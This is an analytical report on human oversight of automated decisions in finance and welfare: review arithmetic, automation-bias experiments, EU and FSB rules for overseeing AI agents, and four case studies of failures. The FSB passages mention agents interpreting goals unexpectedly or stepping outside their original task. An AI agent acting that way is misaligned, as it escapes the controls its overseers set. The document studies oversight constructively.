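A great advantage of the floor as a limit on delegation is that supervisors need only two totals to enforce it and do not have to understand the model. Identifiable people also remain accountable for the limit, since the Committee chose 72.5% and national authorities decided whether to adopt it.

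The floor is imprecise, however, because a bank whose loans really are safe may have to hold as much capital as one with an optimistic model. Once the floor applies, the bank also has some reason to replace its safest loans with riskier ones that carry the same standard weight, because a higher risk estimate from its own model no longer raises its total requirement. The floor is only as good as the standard weights, which people can also get wrong.

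A compliance department can't simply copy the capital floor, because alerts, unlike units of capital, aren't interchangeable. If a bank required its anti-laundering software to raise at least 72.5% as many alerts as the old rules did, the software could meet the target with useless ones. A closer equivalent would be a list of cases that the software may never clear by itself, such as any business that suddenly starts receiving money from dozens of student accounts. That list would have caught the 60 students and their letting agency whatever score the model gave them, but the bank's reviewers would also have had to check every honest letting agency near a university each September.

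## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Checking every honest letting agency near a university each September is dull work, and the bank would rely on its reviewers to notice the one dishonest agency among them. All three positions depend on such reviewers. Even the critics, who doubt that reviewers can change much, propose some remedies that would give them more knowledge and authority.

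In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty software seem safe to adopt. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm.

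### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gets 4% of cases wrong and a person reviews all of them. If e is the system's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the error rate after review is

e × (1 − c)

If two organisations each have 400 errors in 10,000 cases, and reviewers at the first catch 80% of them while reviewers at the second catch 20%, the first is left with 80 errors (0.8% of cases) and the second with 320 (3.2%). Both can truthfully say that a person checks every decision, but the second organisation's customers are four times as likely to suffer an error.

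The formula assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct result. If they reverse a share w of correct results, they add (1 − e) × w to the error rate. The table shows what happens if w is 3%.

| | Reviewers catch 80% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| They never reverse a correct result | 0.8% wrong | 3.2% wrong |
| They reverse 3% of correct results | 3.7% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

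Without review, 4% would be wrong. The attentive reviewers in the bottom row therefore barely change the error rate, and the inattentive ones raise it, because an accurate system produces far more correct results to spoil than errors to fix. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are more harmful than the ones it adds.

Alert reviewers are also limited by seeing only what the system flagged. At the higher of its two thresholds, the invented bank had 5,000 alerts, 600 of them illicit, and missed 400 other illicit transactions. Reviewers who made no mistakes would clear the 4,400 harmless alerts, but the bank would still miss those 400 transactions. If reviewers wrongly closed a fifth of the 600 illicit alerts, the bank would miss 520. Reviewing alerts can spare innocent customers, but it can't reduce the number of illicit transactions the bank misses and may well increase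 it.

### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is the best-known reason reviewers fail to correct the machine. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it instead of working out an answer independently. If the machine is right 96% of the time, agreeing is usually sensible, so the habit is hard to break when the machine is wrong.

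Reviewers who work through alert queues can develop the opposite habit of disagreeing with the machine. At the invented bank's lower threshold, only 4% of alerts were correct, so an analyst would close 24 harmless ones for every illicit one. An analyst who closed all of them unread would be right 96% of the time. Telling that analyst to be more sceptical of software would not help.

Volume and time pressure strengthen both habits. An analyst with 20 minutes for an alert can look up who else pays the same letting agency, but might not if the queue doubles and the time per alert falls to ten. In extreme cases, a person has too little time to take in the situation and respond, as when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before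 the collision.

People may also lose the skill that review requires. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. DIGIT notes that the FSB's final report of October 2026 also names deskilling as a risk.

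Overriding the machine is often harder and riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. Agreeing may take one click, while overriding may require a written reason and a supervisor's signature, and the reviewer may share the blame if the machine was right. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report on a European Commission experiment in which professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI, and worried that they got no feedback on whether decisions had been right. Anti-laundering analysts have a similar lack of feedback, since years may pass before anyone learns that a closed alert was a real case.

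### Experiments with faulty advice

Several experiments have tested reviewers by giving them advice the researchers knew was biased or wrong. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people recruited online chose job candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations. In each of four trials, participants picked three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. One trial had no AI advice, and the others had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice.

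With neutral advice or none, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. With biased advice, they favoured the group that the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, is too strong, because 90% was the upper end of the range and the participants were not a sample of recruiters. HRD reports that testing participants' unconscious associations before they started reduced the bias by 13%.

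Four of the candidates were equally good, so no single recommendation was plainly wrong, and a participant would have had to notice a pattern across several choices. People seem to be bad at noticing such patterns. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), participants made 60 hiring decisions, first alone, then with advice that favoured men or women, then alone again. They followed the advice 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable, and only eight of the 294 participants spotted the gender bias.

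Kuhl and Bush gave some participants counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to change for the AI to give a different answer. After the advice stopped, participants who had seen no explanations continued to lean the way the AI had leaned, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Because the explanations didn't make people's behaviour neutral, a firm can't assume that adding them to a reviewer's screen will correct a biased system.

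Medical cases are a stricter test because they have a right answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors received suggestions with planted errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. The study was small, but its participants had the expertise and training that oversight policies usually call for.

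The European Commission's experiment is the largest of these and the hardest to interpret. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

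About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference to how much participants relied on the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore say they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

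Participants rejected much of the machine's advice, but some of its bias still affected their decisions. Professionals deciding alone had somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against both women and Italians.

The Commission's summary, by the EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the results, but the second is less certain because no group in the experiment left the decision entirely to the model. The generic model strongly favoured men, and people who followed its advice only slightly more often than chance probably reduced that bias a good deal. However, they ignored the advice fairly indiscriminately, so they also lost the useful part. The stakes were a few euros, and professionals who expected an appeal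 or a lawsuit might have checked the advice more carefully.

### When reviewers did help

Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, using a risk score from software as a guide. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones the software should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

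A likely reason is that the workers had also heard what the caller said, while the score came from administrative records. Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found in a review of 106 experiments that combining people with AI tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, although on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

By this standard, the reviewer in the student laundering case was badly placed to correct the software, because the screen showed nothing that the software didn't already have. A phone call to the letting agency might have added new information. A call of less than 20 minutes to the builder whose wage payments the fraud rule blocked might have done the same.

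### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in law enforcement and border control.

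These are sensible conditions, but a system could meet them and still have reviewers who catch only one error in five. Awareness seems to be a weak safeguard, since the professionals in the Commission's experiment knew that their model discriminated. While the Act was still a proposal, the article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. The final text contains a general duty to test high-risk systems but doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A developer who never measured what share their reviewers catch could plausibly claim to have complied with Article 14, which is close to what Green had warned about.

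### Officials' doubts about the human in the loop

Financial officials have begun to question the arrangement for a different reason: agents act too often for people to approve everything. Participants at roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026) in February said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a forum of outside experts, said much the same that month (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

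Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials from the Bank and the FSB said publicly in May that reviewing individual outputs was inadequate and that it was more important for people to keep responsibility for the whole process. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, raised the subject at a central bankers' conference in Portugal, in a speech mostly about financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that a human in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic".

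A rough calculation supports her. If an agent takes 50,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all takes 833 hours a day, or about 119 people working seven hours each. The firm would lose much of the agent's benefit by employing that many people. If it employed only ten, each would have to approve an action about every five seconds.

Making a senior manager responsible for the whole process doesn't remove the problem of review, though, because the manager is further from the cases than an analyst and has to rely on someone else's evidence that the process works. Members of the consortium suggested part of an answer in June. The Bank of England records that they stressed the importance of governing and testing a whole AI system, including how its components interact. If a firm drops case-by-case approval without adding such tests, its manager will be accountable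 for a process that nobody is checking.

In its June draft, the FSB tried to find a middle course. It said that oversight is meaningful only when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It listed several forms of oversight, including approval of every decision, intervention only when the system reports low confidence, limits that people set in advance, a "kill switch" and a customer's right to appeal. For agents, it suggested requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original task, and possibly authorisation by two people for payments above a certain value.

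In October, the final guidance went further and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Such triggers direct reviewers' limited attention to the actions where mistakes would do the most harm. But somebody has to identify those actions beforehand. A trigger at £10,000 would have missed all 60 students, who each paid about £2,000 a month. A trigger based on low confidence misses every error the system makes with high confidence.

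The FSB's draft guidance called agents "synthetic employees" and advised firms to adapt their human resources controls to them. The final guidance drops the term and warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". A manager who has watched a new analyst handle 50 easy cases well can reasonably expect a decent attempt at a slightly harder one, but that inference is riskier with an agent. Firms would be safer setting the triggers by how much damage an action could do than by how well the agent has done on easier work.

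### Approving cases, approving rules and supervising results

Human reviewers catch different errors depending on whether they approve each case, approve the rule that decides the cases, or watch the results and step in when they look wrong.

| | What the person sees | Errors they are well placed to catch | Errors they will tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | One customer's details and the system's output | A harmless case that looks odd in the data | Bias that shows only across many cases |
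| Approving each rule | The wording of the rule and, ideally, its effect on past cases | A rule that is too broad or unlawful | Patterns for which nobody has proposed a rule |
| Supervising results | Totals, trends, complaints and samples | Bias, drift and a sudden rise in blocked payments | Harm that nobody reports or measures |

Approving each rule takes far less time than approving each payment, so it suits the fraud agent. But one careless approval affects every payment the rule covers. The analyst was wrong to approve the rule against bursts of small transfers, and the bank would have repeated that mistake for every employer of casual workers on every payday until somebody complained.

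Supervising results would have exposed the bias in the Washington experiment quickly, because counting who got interviews reveals a pattern that can't be seen in individual choices. It works less well for money laundering, where the bank seldom learns the true outcome, and it always comes too late for the first people harmed. A bank could reasonably use all three, keeping approval of individual cases for actions that are hard to undo, such as closing a customer's account. Staff would then have fewer cases to approve and more time for each.

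### How to tell whether a reviewer is working

Override rates are the easiest evidence to collect. The FSB's draft advised firms to investigate both reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends and those who override it so often that the agent must be faulty. Between those extremes, a firm can learn little from the rate. If a system errs in 4% of cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and reverses no correct decisions will override 3.2% of all decisions, the same rate as someone who reverses 3.2% of them at random. The Commission's experiment showed that even when reviewers often disagree with a system, its bias can partly remain. To learn anything from overrides, a firm has to have someone else re-examine samples of both overrides and approvals.

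The firm can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting cases with known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds, much as airports project images of fictitious weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If a reviewer finds eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Finding 40 out of 50 narrows it to about 67% to 89%. The firm also has to plant correct cases that look suspicious, or it will reward reviewers who reject too much.

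Testers can plant only the mistakes they think of, though. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases that look artificial, so the best source of cases is probably the firm's own past errors with the details changed.

Time per case is useful mainly as a warning. An analyst who closes alerts in 40 seconds when the work should take 20 minutes might be experienced or might not be reading them, and the firm can plant errors to find out which. Firms can also have reviewers judge some cases before they see the machine's answer. If reviewers then move towards that answer once they see it, including when it is wrong, the firm has measured automation bias among its staff.

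A good test result is of limited use if reviewers have a reason not to act on what they find. The FSB's draft recommended performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, and said that people who did not build a system should monitor it after launch. A fraud team judged on how fast it approves rules has a reason to approve them without checking them carefully. Its bank could test for this by planting a few rules that would block ordinary wage payments and counting how many the team approves.

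## Who answered when automated risk judgements failed

Regulators expect the firm and its managers to answer when a monitoring system fails, while critics expect that nobody will have known enough about the system, or had enough control over it, to answer properly. Courts, regulators and parliaments have examined four large failures, two at banks and two in welfare systems, closely enough to test both expectations. Only one of the four involved machine learning, so they are weaker evidence about AI than about how people behave once software makes the judgements.

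### A new risk model at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office ran the portfolio from London and took positions so large that the press called one of its traders the London Whale.

The unit had a $95 million limit on its value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a fixed period if markets behave as they have in the past. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2013), which explains the regulator's fine on the bank, describes what happened as the unit approached the limit.

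On 9 January the unit's value at risk was $88 million, and by 16 January it was over the limit. By 25 January it had reached $111 million, above even a temporary limit, which was $110 million according to the FCA and $105 million according to a US Senate report. Managers were waiting for a new model, which they had commissioned in 2011 because they thought the old one was too cautious. They were assured in a message that the limit problems would end once the new model took effect the following Monday. Under the new model the portfolio's value at risk was $66 million, more than 40% below the previous day's figure.

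Staff had told managers to expect the new model to cut the figure by 44%, but nobody lowered the limit to match. The same cut would have reduced the $95 million limit to about $53 million and the $110 million limit to about $62 million, so the portfolio would have breached either one on the new model's first day.

Some of the fall was due to a spreadsheet error. The bank's own inquiry found that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values, rather than by their average as the modeller had intended, which halved the result. The FCA adds that the bank could not say how often this happened. The bank had not tested the model enough against past results, and the portfolio's managers had wanted to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

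Other measures still gave warning. The portfolio's estimated loss in a year of severe market stress doubled to $6.3 billion between 18 January and 22 February. A risk officer thought the new numbers looked "like garbage", but the bank's modelling specialists correctly replied that the portfolio's growth explained them. A third measure had been over its limit since 6 January, but when a senior manager heard about this in February, they replied that they "had no memory of this limit".

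A responsibility gap is difficult to find here. People chose the model, knew that it would lower the figure, and had two other measures that contradicted it. Unusually detailed records also survived, including a spreadsheet in which the traders compared their own valuations with market prices. On 16 March the spreadsheet showed a difference of $498 million, while the traders reported a loss of $4 million for that day.

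In September 2013 the FCA fined the bank £137.6 million (about $220 million). The OCC fined it $300 million and listed poor development and use of models among the bank's failings. Two other American regulators fined its parent company $200 million each. A settlement with the US derivatives regulator over manipulative trading added $100 million in October (CFTC, 2013). In 2015 the bank agreed to pay $150 million to investors who said it had misled them, according to Family Wealth Report.

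Ina Drew, who ran JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, resigned. The bank dismissed three people in London, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, took a pay cut of several million dollars, according to Lincoln Daily News. Prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses but dropped the case, partly because they no longer trusted their main witness, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting U.S. Attorney Announces Filing Of Motion To Dismiss Pending Charges* (2017). Fox Business' *SEC to Drop Civil Charges Against Ex-J.P. Morgan 'London Whale' Traders* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission then dropped its civil case against the same men. The FCA fined Achilles Macris, the head of the London operation, about £793,000 for not telling regulators about his concerns, according to the Irish Times' *UK watchdog fines ex-JPMorgan banker over 'London Whale' trades*.

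All of these actions concerned hiding or withholding information. Gandel (2013) pointed out in *Why JPMorgan's 'London Whale' was set free* that prosecutors had charged neither Drew nor the risk officers who signed off on the new model. The bank was held accountable for the model, but no individual faced a legal penalty for it.

The FCA's notice quotes Dimon by name but refers to the managers and traders responsible for the portfolio only by labels such as "CIO London management". Macris argued in court that this phrase identified him, but Britain's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2017. American Banker's *Ex-JPMorgan Executive Fined $1.1 Million over London Whale* explains that anyone a notice identifies has the right to respond to it before publication. This right is fair to the accused, but it gives a regulator who wants a quick settlement with a bank a good reason to leave names out.

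### The payments TD Bank did not monitor

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over its money laundering controls. Its monitoring software applied fixed rules, called scenarios, to customers' payments. According to the criminal charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the software did not check 92% of the bank's transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. They included domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and transfers between the bank's own accounts.

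Most of that money was presumably legitimate, and prosecutors accept that the total includes low-risk payments. But three criminal networks moved about $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.

The bank had narrowed its monitoring by about 2011 and never systematically reviewed the decision. When staff proposed monitoring domestic transfers in 2012, an executive refused. The OCC criticised the monitoring in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Internal auditors found faults in 2018 and 2020, and three sets of consultants also found faults. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine.

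Cost explains much of this. TD's executives expected every department's budget to stay flat, and the bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26%. Executives approved changes to the rules for high-risk countries only if the changes did not increase the number of false positives. The invented bank that set its alert threshold according to its headcount had a milder form of the same problem.

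The most instructive failure involved Zelle, an app for sending money to other people. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two existing scenarios, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal customers to $10,000 of Zelle payments in any 30 days, so these scenarios could hardly ever raise an alert. In July 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank used "scenario based monitoring" for Zelle. The statement was accurate and would have reassured any examiner who didn't compare the thresholds with the cap.

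Staff understood the weaknesses well. In October 2021 the lead technologist for the anti-laundering programme asked a manager what criminals thought of the bank, and the manager answered, "Easy target". Some failures had nothing to do with software. Branch staff filed over 500 reports of large cash deposits that did not identify the man making the deposits, who had given employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Five other employees helped a different network open and keep accounts.

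The case partly supports the critics' argument about many hands. The executive legally responsible for the American programme believed its technology was someone else's concern, because the technology team reported to the global head of anti-laundering. Reed and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control. Analysts at TD had knowledge without control. But prosecutors say senior executives, who had control, also knew of the deficiencies, so dividing the work gave people an excuse but left no real gap in accountability.

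The plea agreement imposed $1.8 billion in penalties and an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3 billion, and the bank also had to accept an asset cap, as White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* notes. An earlier penalty for this kind of failure had evidently done little to change TD's priorities. In 2013, the bank paid $37.5 million after failing to report a Florida lawyer's fraud in time, even though its software had raised numerous alerts.

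Prosecutors identified the three senior managers in the charge only as Individual-1, Individual-2 and Individual-3. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said "no individual involved in TD Bank's illegal conduct is off limits". TD's chief executive retired in early 2025, sooner than planned, after the bank cut his pay.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

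The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

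The model only selected people for checks, and the financial ruin came from what officials did afterwards. If parents could not account for a small part of their childcare costs, the tax office often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. Officials believed that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used. In one such case in 2014, about 300 families lost their allowance.

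Tens of thousands of parents suffered, but nobody knows how many would have been spared if the tax office had picked parents to check at random. The scandal is good evidence that a learned risk definition can discriminate and that officials may act on it without understanding it. It is much weaker evidence that machine learning caused the harm, because people had written and upheld the repayment rule.

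In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that the office had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman criticised the office that August. When parents asked for their files in 2019, some received page after page of blacked-out text.

In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors also decided that January not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Because one part of the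 state was paying another, the fine mattered mostly as a public finding of fault. The compensation scheme for parents has cost the government billions.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic that was easy to check. Welfare recipients have to report their income every fortnight because their payments depend on it. From 2015, the government took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

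Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job, claims benefits in the second half and correctly reports no income. The calculation spreads her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have lied and to owe money. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Officials had long used averaging, but they had usually checked with employers before relying on it. The new scheme dropped most of those checks and left recipients to disprove the debt.

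Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averages. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from the ruling. The scheme continued until Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, challenged it in the Federal Court with a legal aid lawyer's help. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

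The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government cancelled the debts, returned the money and paid a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence emerged that officials had known more about the scheme's illegality than was assumed in the first settlement.

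Individuals answered more fully here than in the other three cases, though slowly. A royal commission, which could compel ministers and officials to testify, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and named the people it held responsible. It found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. In September 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of department, but the law did not permit penalties against people who had already left. In February 2025 the national anti-corruption commission reversed an earlier refusal and began investigating six people the royal commission had referred to it.

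### How much of this is evidence about AI

JPMorgan's model was a conventional statistical estimate that ran partly on spreadsheets. TD used fixed rules, and Robodebt used division. An investigator could show exactly where any of these went wrong, as JPMorgan's inquiry did with a single faulty formula. Only the Dutch model learned its definition of risk from data.

The cases therefore can't show how investigators would cope with a system that nobody can read. But if senior people rarely face penalties even when the software is as simple as Robodebt's, the opacity of machine learning cannot be the main reason they escape. More familiar causes seem to be enough, such as divided responsibilities, settlements that don't name the responsible managers, and managers who leave before an inquiry reports. A firm that replaced TD's scenarios with a learned model would still have all of those problems,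 and might also lose the written rules that let prosecutors compare the Zelle thresholds with the Zelle cap.

Authorities have begun taking enforcement action over learned models, mostly outside compliance monitoring. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to help decide who could borrow. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discriminatory results, and that it had scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to test its models and report on them to the state. The settlement was with the company, as is usual with simpler systems too.

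### Who paid, and how long it took

The delay in the table runs from the first well-documented warning to the first major official finding or penalty for the failure.

| | JPMorgan | TD Bank | Dutch benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Older statistics | Fixed rules | Machine learning, plus a harsh repayment rule | Simple arithmetic |
| Who set the definition | The investment unit and its modellers | Anti-laundering executives | Tax officials, with the courts' support on repayment | Officials and ministers |
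| Who could see the fault | Risk staff and managers | Analysts, auditors, executives and the OCC | An internal lawyer and the ombudsman | Government lawyers and a tribunal |
| Who exposed it | Newspapers | Police and prosecutors | Parents, their lawyers, journalists and MPs | Recipients and legal aid lawyers |
| Surviving records | Emails, limit reports and a spreadsheet | Messages, audits and budgets | Files, many of them redacted | Legal advice, emails and testimony |
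| Cost to the institution | About $1 billion in fines | About $3 billion and an asset cap | Fines and billions in compensation | Cancelled debts, refunds and settlements |
| Consequences for senior people | A resignation, a pay cut and one fine for withholding information | A pay cut and an early retirement | The government resigned | Public findings of misconduct |
| Delay | 20 months | 12 years | Nearly 4 years | 5 years |

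The institution paid in all four cases, which supports the regulators' view. Shareholders bore most of the cost at the banks, and taxpayers, including some of the victims, bore it in the welfare cases.

Senior people suffered some consequence in every case too, if informal ones such as a lost job or a damaged reputation count, as they do for Bovens. Formal penalties were much rarer, and the most prominent one, the fine on Macris, was for his dealings with the regulator. None of the cases tests Britain's Senior Managers Regime, because JPMorgan's losses came four years before it began and the others happened elsewhere. Robodebt suggests that an inquiry makes individuals answer when it can compel testimony and is willing to publish names.

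These cases show little sign of the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for its failures. No analyst was publicly blamed for closing an alert. The TD employees who faced charges had helped criminals, and prosecutors accused JPMorgan's traders of lying about losses.

Automation hid some individual harms. An analyst at TD could not investigate a payment that the software had never checked, and a Dutch parent could not know that nationality had raised a risk score. JPMorgan's new model removed one warning for about two months, while the portfolio more than tripled from its size in December. But people usually noticed the fault in the system quite early. The long delays came afterwards, when managers rejected advice, postponed repairs or declined to appeal a ruling that might have set a precedent. In Australia, automation may have hastened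 discovery, because the system sent so many wrong demands so quickly that recipients could see others had received them too.

### The failures that never came to light

These cases are a poor sample of automated failures in general. They became famous because the losses were very large or there were many victims, and because someone outside the institution could prove what had happened. The record leaves out a bank whose monitor misses a laundering network for ten years, with no informant and no arrest, and a bank that finds a fault in its model and fixes it within a week.

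This makes it hard to tell whether automation reduces accountability. Suppose there are 100 serious failures in which people made the judgements and 100 in which software did. Investigators uncover 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, and a senior manager faces a penalty in half of the failures they uncover. Managers are therefore penalised for 20 of the 100 human failures but only 10 of the 100 software failures. Anyone who studied only the uncovered failures would wrongly conclude that automation makes no difference, because the penalty rate among them is 50% for both groups.

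A fair test also needs a baseline of failures that involved no automated judgement. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. In 2020 the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty from the OCC, a heavier personal penalty than any regulator imposed over the London Whale. The difference might mean that executives escape punishment more easily when a model contributed to the harm, or only that cheating customers angers people more than losing a bank's own money.

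One famous case isn't enough to decide between these explanations. It would be better to take every money laundering order a regulator issued over, say, 20 years, sort the orders by how far each bank relied on software, and count how often the regulator also penalised a named executive. This would still leave out failures that nobody discovered, but it would not depend on which ones made the news.

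## What records make a machine's judgement auditable

Investigators could work out what had gone wrong at JPMorgan because emails, limit reports and a spreadsheet happened to survive. A bank that wants outsiders to check its monitoring system needs a decision record for each judgement. This record stores the inputs, system version, settings, output and human actions so that someone else can reconstruct the judgement. These pieces are often stored in separate systems, and staff may update any of them without keeping the old version.

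A policy of good record-keeping is not enough to make a machine's judgement auditable. Responding to the FSB's draft guidance, Shankar S complained that its 12 practices list what a firm should have, such as a risk assessment process, but do not define when the firm can show, rather than assert, that these measures worked for a particular decision.

### An audit of one cleared payment

In the invented laundering case, a reviewer closed alerts on two of the 60 students. Suppose the bank also had a language model that read the bank's written policy and the customer's account history and drafted a recommendation for the reviewer. In March, one of the two students pays £2,000 to the letting agency, the software raises an alert and the reviewer closes it. Eighteen months later, after the police have found the scheme, an examiner from the regulator asks why the reviewer closed the alert.

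By then the bank has retrained its scoring model, raised the threshold from 10% to 15%, replaced the language model and tightened its policy on rent payments. The examiner therefore needs the March version of each.

| Item | What the March record shows | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A student with ordinary spending and a £2,000 payment marked "rent" | The examiner sees today's account, which the police have frozen, and the payment looks obviously suspicious |
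| Model and prompt versions | The scoring model from February, and the language model and prompt then in use | The examiner tests the new scoring model, gets 40% and wrongly concludes that the old one had given a strong warning |
| Threshold | 10% | The examiner applies today's 15% and cannot see why there was an alert |
| Policy text in force | Reviewers need not look up who receives a rent payment | The examiner blames the reviewer for breaking a rule that the bank wrote in June |
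| Output | A score of 12% and a recommendation to close the alert | The examiner cannot tell whether the reviewer followed the software or overrode it |
| Stated reasons | The payment is "consistent with student rent" | Nobody knows what the reviewer read before deciding |
| Reviewer's action | Closed after four minutes, without looking up the agency | A careful review and a single click look the same |
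| Who approved the settings | The head of compliance for the policy, and the data team's leader for the threshold and inputs | The reviewer is the only person the examiner can question |

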